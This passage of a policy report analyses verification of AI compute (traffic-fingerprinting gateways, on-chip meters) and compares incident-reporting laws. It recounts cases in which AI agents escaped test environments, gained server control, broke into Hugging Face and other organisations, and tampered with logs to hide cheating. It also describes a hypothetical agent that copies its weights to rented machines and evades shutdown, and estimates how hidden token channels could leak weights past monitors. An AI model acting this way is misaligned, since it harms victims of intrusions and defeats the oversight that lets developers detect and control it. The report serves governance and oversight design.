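Researchers have worked out the basic protocol, but Ansari describes it as immature, and no one has shown that it is both efficient and secure against a determined cheat. Baker and colleagues worry that a developer could design data and code to pass a partial repeat. Even a perfect set of records would not reveal a second training run that the developer never declared.

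### Fingerprinting everything that enters and leaves

Cankaya and colleagues propose recording a fingerprint of all the traffic between a data center and the outside world. A secret training run is of limited use if nobody can get the results out. Their "Secure Gateway Device" would work like this:

1. The operator routes every data link to the outside through the device. Inspectors monitor the building to make sure there are no other links.
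2. The device overwrites technical details in each data packet that could carry a hidden message, and sends the packets out on a fixed schedule. Both sides contribute to the random numbers it uses.
3. It computes hashes of the contents and sends only these to the inspector.
4. The operator stores the full contents.
5. The inspector later selects some of the hashes. The operator must supply the matching data to a secure facility, which repeats the declared work and checks that it produces the same output.

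The inspector never receives users' messages, the developer's code or the weights. The operator can confirm this because an optical splitter gives it a copy of everything the inspector receives. The two sides don't have to trust the same processor, which matters if they are rival governments that would each suspect the other's chips.

Some information would still leak out. AI models choose their words partly at random, so a dishonest operator could hide a message in those choices. Even after the secure facility has repeated the work, each token could still carry about 0.1 bits of hidden information. In the worst case, where every chip serves users and the operator manipulates every answer, a cluster of 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens per second could leak 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. The operator could also send information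 by faking hardware failures, but only about 1,000 bits a day.

Making inference exactly repeatable would remedy the larger leak, because the checking facility could then require identical output. Cankaya and colleagues point out that inference is already repeatable when the hardware, software and grouping of requests are the same, and that the Chinese developer DeepSeek has published software for this. The operator would have to log all three conditions.

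Nobody has built the device, but the researchers simulated it in software at about 39 megabits per second, roughly 2,500 times slower than a typical data center link. Similar equipment already handles full speed in other settings, and the researchers expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. That estimate doesn't include the secure facility or monitoring the building.

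The device would also fail to detect secret work inside the data center if the results stayed there. A developer could train an undeclared model, use it on site for research and send out only the most valuable conclusions, which might fit in a few pages. Cankaya and colleagues suggest additional taps on the links between chips to make this harder.

### Meters on the chip

The most direct approach is for each chip to count its own operations. Ansari compares three designs that differ in how much new hardware they need.

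The cheapest method uses counters already built into the chips. Nvidia's H100 can record its operations, memory use, power use and traffic with other chips, and new software could report those figures to a regulator. But Nvidia built the counters to help engineers find faults, so the counters have little protection against tampering. They also switch off when a customer uses confidential computing.

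A second design places thousands of small security circuits across the chip. Each has an allowance that shrinks as the chip works. Unless the authority in charge renews the allowance, the chip stops working properly when it runs out. Ten thousand of these circuits would take up less than 1 percent of an H100. The design can ration computing power as well as measure it, so the authority could also shut down the chips.

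The third is the guarantee processor proposed by Petrie and colleagues, which would sit beside the AI chip and release only an agreed fact, such as whether a training run stayed below a threshold. Ansari notes that nobody has yet published how much it would slow the chip. He suggests using the existing counters for national regulation, where providers cooperate, and developing the guarantee processor for international agreements.

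In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought developers could design and test one version of this processor in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. In April 2026, Ansari still found no working prototype of on-chip metering. Baker and colleagues see a further problem in the supply chain, because a government that distrusts a rival's chips would also distrust the meters inside them and would need a way to check that the finished circuit matches the published design.

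### How ready the methods are

Ansari's April survey rates 20 ways of overseeing AI hardware. The table shows its ratings for the methods described here that are among those 20. The survey does not rate fingerprinting a whole cluster's traffic.

| Method | Ansari's rating | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Billing records | Deployable now | Covers one provider at a time |
| Classifying work | Deployable now with cooperative users; near-term otherwise | Untested against disguise |
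| Power monitoring | Deployable now for rough detection; near-term for identifying AI | Other computing looks similar |
| On-site inspection | Deployable now | Takes many staff and isn't continuous |
| Re-running saved training records | Needs research | No protocol proven secure |
| On-chip metering and guarantee processors | Needs research | No working prototype of a meter |

Ansari's September survey covers the oversight of models in use and gives much more favorable ratings, but they are not directly comparable with April's because the definitions changed, although he describes the scale as identical. In April, "currently deployable" meant that a working prototype or production system existed. In September, it meant that a major company was using the underlying technology, even if nobody had turned it into a reliable tool for regulators. A second person rated seven of the 20 methods in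 the September survey, matched the original ratings on five, and differed by one step on the other two.

Koopmanschap and Barten sound more optimistic. They expect that inspectors could reliably prevent violations at known data centers by combining cameras, measurements of power and traffic, on-chip checks and re-running computations. But their confidence depends on the authorities being able to cut the power if the checks leave any doubt. Ansari applies a stricter test, whether each method can verify a claim while the data center keeps running, so the two assessments are compatible. Koopmanschap and Barten also consider only technical feasibility. A government would face strong political and commercial resistance if it tried to shut down a site worth tens of billions of dollars.

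The eight proposed international agreements reviewed tend to favor simple methods. Seven include on-site inspectors, four include cryptographic proof of training, and three include re-running declared work. Baker and colleagues add whistleblower programs and staff interviews, which need no new technology. How well these programs and interviews work depends on how many employees know about a violation and how loyal those employees are.

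### What a count of operations leaves out

Even an exact count of training operations would not show what a model can do. The Commission itself calls training compute "an imperfect proxy" for a model's abilities. It gives the example of a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train but can only transcribe speech. Another model trained with the same number of operations could write software, give medical advice and plan an attack.

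The relationship between training compute and ability also weakens after training. Ansari argues in his September survey that an ability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers immediately might take only 10²⁴ in one that tries many answers or reasons for longer. These numbers are illustrative and were not measured. Existing thresholds don't count the computing a model does in use, and the amount of training needed for a given ability keeps falling.

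The AI Act allows for some of this. The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it was trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations, and must adjust the threshold when changes in technology make that necessary. According to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII*, the Commission also has to consider the number of parameters and the quality or size of the training data. Ansari reports that Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10²⁶ and reviewing it regularly. That would spare developers whose models are no longer at the frontier, but it would also let more capable models escape the presumption of systemic risk.

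The purpose of a job is even harder to infer from a count. Suppose the customer with 760 H100s uses 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations over its 90 days to modify an open model that another company trained with 10²⁵ operations. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original total, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations here, so the customer would have nothing to report. The bill for the chips would be the same whether the customer had taught the model to read medical scans or removed the training that made it refuse to help with weapons.

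## Laws that require incident reports

Counting computing operations does not show whether a thief has copied a model or a developer has lost control of one. The people who run the model or the machines usually find out first, and incident-reporting laws require some of them to tell an authority. These laws include cybersecurity laws for companies that run data centers and rent out computing power, and newer AI laws for developers of the most capable models.

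### One theft and two clocks

A hypothetical case makes the laws easier to compare. A developer has trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, enough to exceed the thresholds in all the AI laws below, and stores it on a cluster rented from a cloud company. Both companies are large and do business in the EU, the UK and the United States. Over a weekend, an intruder copies the model's weights.

- On Monday at 9 a.m., the provider's staff notice that 250 gigabytes have left the cluster for an unknown address, and they suspect an attack.
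- On Thursday at 9 a.m., after looking into it, the provider tells the developer.
- On Friday at 9 a.m., the developer confirms from its own logs that the files were the weights.

So far, nobody has used the stolen model to hurt anyone.

A reporting law has to specify who must report, what event triggers the duty, when the reporting period starts and how long it lasts. It must also say who receives the report, who else may see it and what the penalty is for not reporting. When the period starts can matter as much as how long it lasts. If both companies had 72 hours from when they reasonably believed that an attack had occurred, the provider would have to report by Thursday morning, just as the developer received the provider's warning. The developer would have until Sunday or Monday, depending on whether that warning was enough for it to reasonably believe that an attack had occurred.

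### Cybersecurity laws for providers

The EU's NIS2 Directive, adopted in 2022, covers cloud and data center companies along with many other essential businesses. Under Article 23, a company must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. The reports go to a national authority or a national cyber-response team, which informs other member states if the incident affects them.

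An implementing regulation of October 2024 defines "significant" incidents for digital services. A cloud company must report a complete outage of more than 30 minutes. It must also report a partial outage of more than an hour that affects over 5 percent of its EU users or over a million of them, whichever is fewer. A data center company must report any complete outage, a partial outage of more than an hour, or a breach of physical access to the site. Both must also report if a suspected malicious act compromises the data they handle.

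The theft in the example fits that last trigger, so the provider's early warning would be due on Tuesday at 9 a.m. and its notification on Thursday. But if the staff had mistaken Monday's transfer for the customer's own backup, the reporting period might not have started until the developer corrected them. A provider that cannot see what its customers are doing may often make this mistake.

Member states must set the maximum fine for the most critical companies at no less than €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. They had to write the directive into national law by October 2024, and many were late.

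The closest US equivalent, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), is not yet in force. Congress passed it in 2022 and left the details to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 and sent the final version to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. The rule was still under review on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected effective date.

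Under the proposal, a company would have 72 hours to report a substantial cyber incident from when it reasonably believes one has occurred, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. A substantial loss of confidentiality would count as such an incident. CISA estimated that the rule would cover about 316,000 entities in 16 sectors, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). Information technology is one of those sectors, and the main exemption is for small businesses, so both companies in the example would probably have to report. If a company does not report, the 2022 act allows CISA to demand information, then issue a subpoena, which the Justice Department can enforce in court.

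The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend existing cyber security rules to data centers, companies that manage other firms' computer systems, and designated critical suppliers (Shelby, 2026, *The UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*). Companies would have to notify their regulator within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident and send a report within 72 hours. A data center operator would also have to alert customers who may be affected, according to Mondaq's *UK to Update Cyber Security Regime with Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*. In the example, that alert could bring the developer into the investigation before Thursday.

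The bill's reporting duty is broader for data centers than for cloud companies. A UK government policy paper proposes that data centers report incidents that "could have had" a significant impact, which includes near misses. Cloud companies would have to report an incident only if it actually affected the operation or security of their systems, according to the UK government's *Incident reporting*. If an output limit had cut off the thief after the first gigabyte, the building's owner might have had to report the attempt, while the cloud company renting space there might not have, even though its staff noticed the attempt.

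The bill was due to enter committee in the House of Lords on 1 September 2026. The compliance site ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026) expected it to become law late that year but to have little practical effect until around 2028, because ministers must first write the detailed regulations.

### AI laws for developers

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious damage to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. A theft of model weights that has hurt nobody does not clearly fit this definition.

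The EU's voluntary code of practice is more specific. Its deadlines run from the time the developer learns that its model was involved:

- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights or a model copying itself out
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for other serious harm

A developer that signed the code would therefore have to report the theft by the following Tuesday or Wednesday. It would then have to send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. A developer that did not sign could argue that it had nothing to report until the theft caused harm.

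California's law has been in force since January 2026. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. It gives them 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. There are four kinds:

- unauthorized access to the weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury
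- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it

The developer in the example would not have to report anything to California. If someone later used the stolen model to kill, the 15 days would start only when the developer discovered the connection, which might never happen. The law requires a report within 24 hours for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but only if they already count as critical safety incidents. Read literally, the 24-hour rule covers a stolen model only after somebody has been hurt. By then, the authorities have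 lost time they could have used to look for the thief or warn possible targets.

The report is short and gives the date, a plain description, the reason the event qualifies, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. California can share reports with the governor, the legislature, the federal government and state agencies, but the reports are exempt from public records requests. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue can be liable for up to $1 million per violation.

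New York uses the same four triggers but allows only 72 hours to report. Governor Hochul signed the current version of the state's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The second condition stops a developer from extending the deadline by delaying a formal conclusion. Reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services.

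Only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue face the penalty, which is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A well-funded laboratory that has trained a frontier model but has little revenue must also report incidents, but it does not face this penalty.

Illinois' SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, also takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the technology vendor Carahsoft. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. It is less clear whether a theft of weights must injure someone to be reportable. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the definitions as closely tracking those of California and New York, which would make injury a requirement. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*, written before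 the governor signed the bill, lists unauthorized access to weights without that condition, but its description may be abbreviated. The developer in the example therefore probably has no duty to report in Illinois, though it would be wise to check.

### Proposals for a federal law

In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill removes the injury condition, so any theft of a frontier model's weights or any loss of control would count. The post *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that three of the bill's four triggers require no harm, and that its 72-hour deadline replaces the 15 days in an earlier proposal.

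In the example, the developer would have to report to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security by Sunday or Monday. State attorneys general could sign up to receive the reports. The penalty would be up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count separately, so a developer that failed to report for 30 days could owe $30 million. The penalty would apply to every frontier developer, regardless of revenue.

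As introduced, the bill would also bar states from imposing their own reporting duties in this field. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Trahan has since been rewriting the bill. Her outline of 19 November would let states keep laws that are more protective, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that the new version would also expand incident reporting, and that Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes. Like the Remote Access Security Act, the bill will lapse if it does not pass by early January 2027. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, which may favor Trahan's version.

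Other proposals would also send reports to the Commerce Department. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), introduced by Representative Nathaniel Moran, covers only incident reports. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), Anthropic has privately circulated a draft bill that would require reports of major safety incidents and override some state reporting laws. As a developer, Anthropic would be subject to those rules.

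The table compares the main duties. The last column shows whether each law or proposal, if in effect, would require someone to report the theft in the example before anyone has been hurt.

| Law and status | Who reports | Main triggers | Deadline | Theft without injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU NIS2 and 2024 regulation: in force | Cloud and data center companies | Outages above set limits; malicious compromise of data; breach of physical access (data centers) | 24 hours for a warning, 72 for a notification, from awareness | Yes, by the provider |
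| US CIRCIA: final rule under review on 11 November 2026 | Mainly larger companies in 16 sectors | Substantial cyber incidents; ransom payments | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 from a payment | Yes, probably by both |
| UK bill: in Parliament in September 2026 | Data centers, cloud companies and others | Significant incidents; also near misses for data centers | 24 hours for a notice, 72 for a report, from awareness | Probably, by the provider |
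| EU AI Act and code of practice: in force; code voluntary | Developers of models with systemic risk | Serious harm; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | Yes, if the developer signed the code |
| California SB 53: in force | Developers above 10²⁶ operations | Four critical safety incidents | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if danger is imminent | No |
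| New York RAISE Act: from 1 January 2027 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations | Same as California | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief; 24 if danger is imminent | No |
| Illinois SB 315: from 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers | Similar to California | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 if danger is imminent | Probably not |
| US FRONTIER Act: bill, July 2026 text | Developers above 10²⁶ operations | Theft of weights, loss of control, catastrophic harm, deception | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 if danger is imminent | Yes, by the developer |

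### When the AI system misuses the cloud

Cloud providers have to report outages and intrusions, and AI developers have to report dangerous events involving their models. These duties may not cover an AI system that misuses the cloud it runs in.

Suppose there was no intruder, and the developer was running its model as an agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own. The agent used the developer's valid login to rent more machines from the same provider, copied its weights onto them and kept working there after the developer thought it had stopped.

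The provider would see a known customer renting more machines, with no outage and no damage to other customers. It would have little reason to suspect a malicious act, so it would probably have no duty to report under NIS2. CIRCIA covers events that jeopardize a system or its data "without lawful authority". The developer was entitled to rent the machines, but it had not authorized the agent to do so. It is unclear under laws about human intruders whether that makes the agent's action unlawful access.

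The developer knows more, but might not have to report either. In California and New York, loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. The deception trigger might apply if the agent had hidden the machines from the developer's monitoring and this showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. It would not apply if the agent had acted openly, or if the developer was running a test designed to provoke such deception. The EU code is clearer, because it requires the developer to report a serious breach in which a model copies itself out within five days. The FRONTIER Act would cover any loss of control, but the bill does not define the term, so it might include both an agent that ignores one instruction and an agent that can no longer be shut down.

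If the agent then broke into another customer's files, the provider would have to report an intrusion in the EU. Its report might describe an ordinary hacker who had taken over a customer's account, because the provider could not see that the account was running an AI agent. The developer might know about the agent but not about the other customer. Two authorities could each receive an incomplete report, or only one could receive a report, which would also be incomplete. New York's new office is allowed to share reports with other government bodies but does not have to.

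The gap is wider for open models. If a start-up runs another company's freely available model on a rented cluster, the state laws leave the duty to report incidents with the company that trained the model, which may have no contact with the start-up and no access to its logs. The start-up has no duty under these laws because it has not trained a frontier model, and the cloud provider has none unless it is also a frontier developer.

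Lawmakers could narrow the gap by requiring providers and their customers to warn each other quickly, as the UK bill would partly do for data centers. They could also accept a joint report. CIRCIA already lets a company have someone else file on its behalf, so a provider could submit the developer's report along with its own. Neither change would help if both companies failed to recognize the agent's behavior as an incident.

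### Duplicate reports

Companies' most obvious objection is the number of reports. If somebody had been injured in the example, and every current law and the two pending cybersecurity regimes were in effect, the developer might have to notify six authorities: the EU's AI Office, CISA, California, New York, and two in Illinois. The provider might have to notify CISA, an EU member state and the UK. Together they might have to file nine reports about one theft, with different forms and deadlines, while the same staff are trying to stop it. Laws on personal data could require more.

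One answer is a single portal, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025 for reports under several EU cybersecurity and data laws. The EU's cybersecurity agency would run it. A portal saves effort only if the authorities that receive the reports also accept the same information. CISA took a small step toward this with a voluntary form introduced on 9 November 2026. According to MeriTalk, the form uses standard terms for attackers' methods, which makes reports easier to compare.

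Another answer is to let one report satisfy several laws. CIRCIA has an exception for companies that report to another federal agency if that agency has an information-sharing agreement with CISA, according to National Law Review. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). His claim can't be checked until the final text is published.

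New York's law has a similar mechanism. Its office can recognize a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as its own and is intended to deal with catastrophic risk. A developer could then follow the federal rule and send New York a copy of its report, which would avoid much of the duplicate work and still give the state the information. CIRCIA would probably not qualify, because it deals with cyberattacks in general, but a law like the FRONTIER Act might. The July version of that act, however, removes the state duties, so a state would receive reports only if its attorney general signed up to receive them. States also could not add a trigger that Congress had overlooked.

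### Legal exposure

A report can also serve as evidence against the company that files it. Developers may worry that regulators or injured people will use it in court, or that other attackers will learn about the weaknesses if it leaks. These concerns give a company a reason to consult its lawyers, which takes time, before it calls an event an incident.

The cybersecurity laws give companies that report incidents fairly strong protection. Under NIS2, reporting an incident does not in itself increase a company's liability. CIRCIA keeps reports out of public records and generally bars federal and state authorities from taking enforcement action against the company using information obtained solely through the reports. Authorities can still act on evidence they find elsewhere.

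The state AI laws mainly protect reports from public disclosure. New York's office must consider sending them to the attorney general, who can sue the developer. In Illinois, the attorney general receives them directly. A developer that reports on time avoids the penalty for failing to report, but may reveal that it broke its own published safety rules, which is a separate violation in New York. Stronger immunity would encourage franker reports, but it could shield a careless developer.

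Confidentiality keeps other companies from using the details of an incident to protect themselves. From 2028, New York's office will publish an annual summary with anonymized information. But so few companies train models with more than 10²⁶ operations that readers may be able to guess which one had a particular incident, and the office may have to leave out the most useful details.

Some laws also protect people who report problems. California prohibits frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law, and requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. Illinois has added further internal reporting duties, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Trahan's July summary of the FRONTIER Act lists no whistleblower protections, but Anthropic's draft includes them.

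California, New York and the FRONTIER Act also let members of the public report incidents. An engineer at the cloud company could therefore tell California about the stolen weights even if her employer had no duty to report the theft. But California's protection against retaliation covers the staff of frontier developers, so it would not help her if her employer trained no frontier models of its own.

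### Too many reports or too few

Companies that commented on CIRCIA warned that its broad definition of an incident would flood CISA with low-impact reports, according to Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). This concern is serious because if one in ten of the 316,000 covered entities reported a single incident each year, CISA would receive about 87 reports a day. Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026) suggest in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* that the series of meetings CISA held with industry in June 2026 may indicate how the final rule will change.

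Severity thresholds are the usual remedy. The EU's thresholds for outage length and the number of users affected are easy to apply because a provider can read both from its monitoring system, but they are less suitable for AI incidents. A theft of model weights does not interrupt service and may affect only one customer, so the EU regulation covers it through the separate trigger for compromised data. California's injury condition is also easy to apply, but it excludes the early warnings most useful for preventing harm.

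The AI laws are much less likely to flood an authority with reports, because they cover so few companies. If 20 developers each reported one event a week, an authority would receive about 1,000 reports a year, or three a day, and a small expert staff could read them all. Legislators can therefore set a lower threshold for frontier developers than for 316,000 businesses, and it is reasonable for the FRONTIER Act to cover any stolen weights. "Loss of control" needs a clearer definition before developers can apply it consistently. Otherwise a cautious company might report every agent that exceeded its instructions, while a competitor with the same problems reported none.

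## How incident reporting has worked in practice

Most AI reporting laws are too new to have a track record. But investigators and companies have published detailed accounts of several recent incidents that show who noticed each one and when the victims found out. The most complete account is of an attack on a cloud company's email service.

### The Exchange Online intrusion

In May 2023, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government began reading messages in Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for businesses and governments. The group had obtained a secret Microsoft key that let it pose as legitimate users. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the group got into the mailboxes of 22 organizations and more than 500 individuals, including the US commerce secretary. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from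 the State Department alone.

The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. It had paid extra for a license that included a log of mailbox access, and its security staff had written a rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", that flagged unusual entries. The rule raised several alerts on 16 June. The rule had produced false alarms before, and the activity could have been normal, but the staff investigated and contacted Microsoft the same day.

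Few, if any, of the other victims had bought the log. Spotting the intrusion in it also required knowing what normal access looked like, and the board heard that few organizations studied the log in detail. Microsoft switched on the extra logging for victims after the discovery, but it had not kept the earlier data for customers without the license, so the Commerce Department, another victim, could not fully reconstruct what the attackers had done.

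Microsoft was also slow to tell people. It warned the Commerce Department on 23 June, 17 days after the attackers first breached it and a week after the State Department's call. Microsoft put off contacting CISA until it could confirm more details, and CISA contacted Microsoft first. Legal restrictions initially kept Microsoft from telling government agencies which of their employees' personal accounts the attackers had entered, so it suggested that the government get a warrant.

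Some victims mistook Microsoft's warnings for spam. Congressman Don Bacon received an email telling him to change his password and thought it looked fraudulent. He changed the password without using the link in the email, and learned why the warning had been sent when the FBI contacted him a month later.

In September 2023, Microsoft publicly gave a probable explanation of how the attackers had obtained the key, but it soon realized that it had no evidence for part of it. It admitted this to the board in November but didn't correct the public statement until March 2024, after the board had asked about it repeatedly. Until then, customers could believe that Microsoft had found and fixed the flaw.

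The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate". Other large cloud companies already had safeguards that Microsoft lacked. The board recommended that providers give customers access logs at no extra charge and keep them for at least six months. It also wanted US providers to tell the government about every suspected attack by a foreign state, "even in the absence of a regulatory obligation to report". It proposed a phone alert distinctive enough that victims would not mistake it for spam.

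### What became of the board

The Cyber Safety Review Board was a federal advisory body of officials and industry experts, loosely modeled on the agency that investigates US plane crashes. The Department of Homeland Security published the board's report on Microsoft on 2 April 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Safety Review Board Report Slams Microsoft Security Failures*.

On 20 January 2025, the first day of President Trump's second term, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the acting secretary cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources". The board had recently begun investigating the hacking of nine US telecommunications companies by Salt Typhoon, a China-backed group. Vasquez (2025) reported that experts warned moves like this could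 make it harder for companies to decide where to spend their security budgets.

Four Senate Democrats later asked the department to revive the board, according to MeriTalk. Its future was still undecided in September 2025. Greene (2025), in *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?*, called the board vital to US cybersecurity but thought the administration could improve on its original design.

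### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its models, including an unreleased research model, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, agents running on these models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident lists several earlier signs of trouble:

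- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a shared message board that OpenAI had not intended to create. It also saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Staff traced it to a test of hacking skills, and the person on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- On 5 July, after an internal server had failed, staff discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. They rebuilt the server and told its developer, JFrog, about the software flaw. The tests resumed on 7 July.

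OpenAI had three chances to intervene before the agents reached Hugging Face. On 5 July, staff treated the problem as a compromised server, and the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand why the agents' messages to one another mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings the company missed or failed to act on.

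Hugging Face found the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, credits the discovery to a system that uses AI to sort through security data. The company could tell that AI agents had carried out the attack, but not which model they used or who ran them. It reported the attack to law enforcement and warned its users.

Its investigators tried to use leading commercial AI models to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. The investigators switched to an open model on their own machines and finished in hours. A smaller victim might not have had the machines or staff to do this.

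On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, another alert went off at OpenAI, and about five and a half hours later staff began stopping the tests. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had saved, and called Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. OpenAI told the public about the incident on 21 July.

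The two companies solved the case by comparing evidence. A central authority with technical staff might have helped by recognizing the server's name and calling OpenAI, if Hugging Face already had the name when it went to law enforcement. Hugging Face has not said when it found the name.

In hindsight, OpenAI claims, its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. An earlier alert would have helped only if staff had responded to it differently than they did to the alert on 27 June.

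### Incidents nobody had noticed

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs. By the next day, Anthropic had found three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. The earliest dated from April.

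Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that provided the test environment. Neither company knew this until the review. Anthropic notified Irregular and the three organizations on 27 July and published its account three days later. It managed to reach two of the organizations, and neither had noticed anything.

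Six of the 141,006 runs were involved, or about one in 23,500. Spot checks would probably have missed them. If reviewers read a random fraction f of the runs, the chance that they miss all six is approximately

(1 − f)⁶

They would have to read about 55,000 runs, or 39 percent of the total, to have a 95 percent chance of finding even one. Software has to do most of this reading, and someone has to decide to run it.

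Two other cases from 2026 took months to come to light. AI agents entered a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program, on 18 June, and the government was told on 10 September, 84 days later. A May incident involving Google's Gemini was not confirmed until September. These dates alone do not show whether the companies were slow to notice the incidents or to disclose them.

### Who knew, and when

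The table covers the three cases for which detailed accounts exist. The last row is inferred from the laws described in the previous section, because no court or regulator is known to have ruled on these cases.

| | Exchange Online | OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Anthropic's three incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it happened | May and June 2023 | 11 to 13 July 2026 | From April 2026 |
| Who noticed first | A customer, the State Department | The victim, Hugging Face | Anthropic, on 23 and 24 July |
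| When the responsible company told victims | From 19 June, over several weeks | 20 July | 27 July; one organization not yet reached by 30 July |
| When authorities heard | The State Department told the FBI on 21 June | Hugging Face told law enforcement by 16 July | Anthropic's account mentions no report to an authority |
| When the public heard | 11 July | 16 July from Hugging Face; 21 July from OpenAI | 30 July |
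| Did a law require a report to an authority? | Probably not from Microsoft under CIRCIA, which had no final rule | Possibly, in California or the EU | Possibly, in the EU |

Neither company reported any deaths, injuries or catastrophic harm, so the only reporting trigger that could apply in California was deception that raises catastrophic risk. OpenAI found that its models had sometimes tried to tamper with their outputs or logs to hide cheating from the program that scored them. A regulator could argue that this tampering qualifies, because the tests measured hacking skill and were not designed to provoke deception. OpenAI could reply that cheating on a test does not materially raise the risk of a catastrophe.

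Both companies' cases could plausibly count as serious cybersecurity breaches under the EU's voluntary code, but some of the models were unreleased research versions, and it is unclear whether the EU's duties apply to those. Hugging Face might have had its own duty under the EU's cybersecurity rules if those rules cover it as a provider.

A shorter legal deadline would have made little difference in Anthropic's case. It notified the victims three days after finding the incidents, but the earliest had gone unnoticed for at least 85 days. Reporting periods usually start when a company learns of an incident, so they don't pressure a company to look for incidents. A deadline could have helped more in Microsoft's case, because the Commerce Department waited a week for a warning while Microsoft was already investigating.

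### What the provider's records could have revealed

Microsoft's records could have exposed the Exchange Online attack sooner. CISA imitated the attackers' method and concluded that they must have left traces in the mailbox log. Microsoft could have kept that log for every customer and searched it. The Cyber Safety Review Board also found that Microsoft would probably have stopped or detected the attack itself if it had checked for login tokens that its own systems had not produced.

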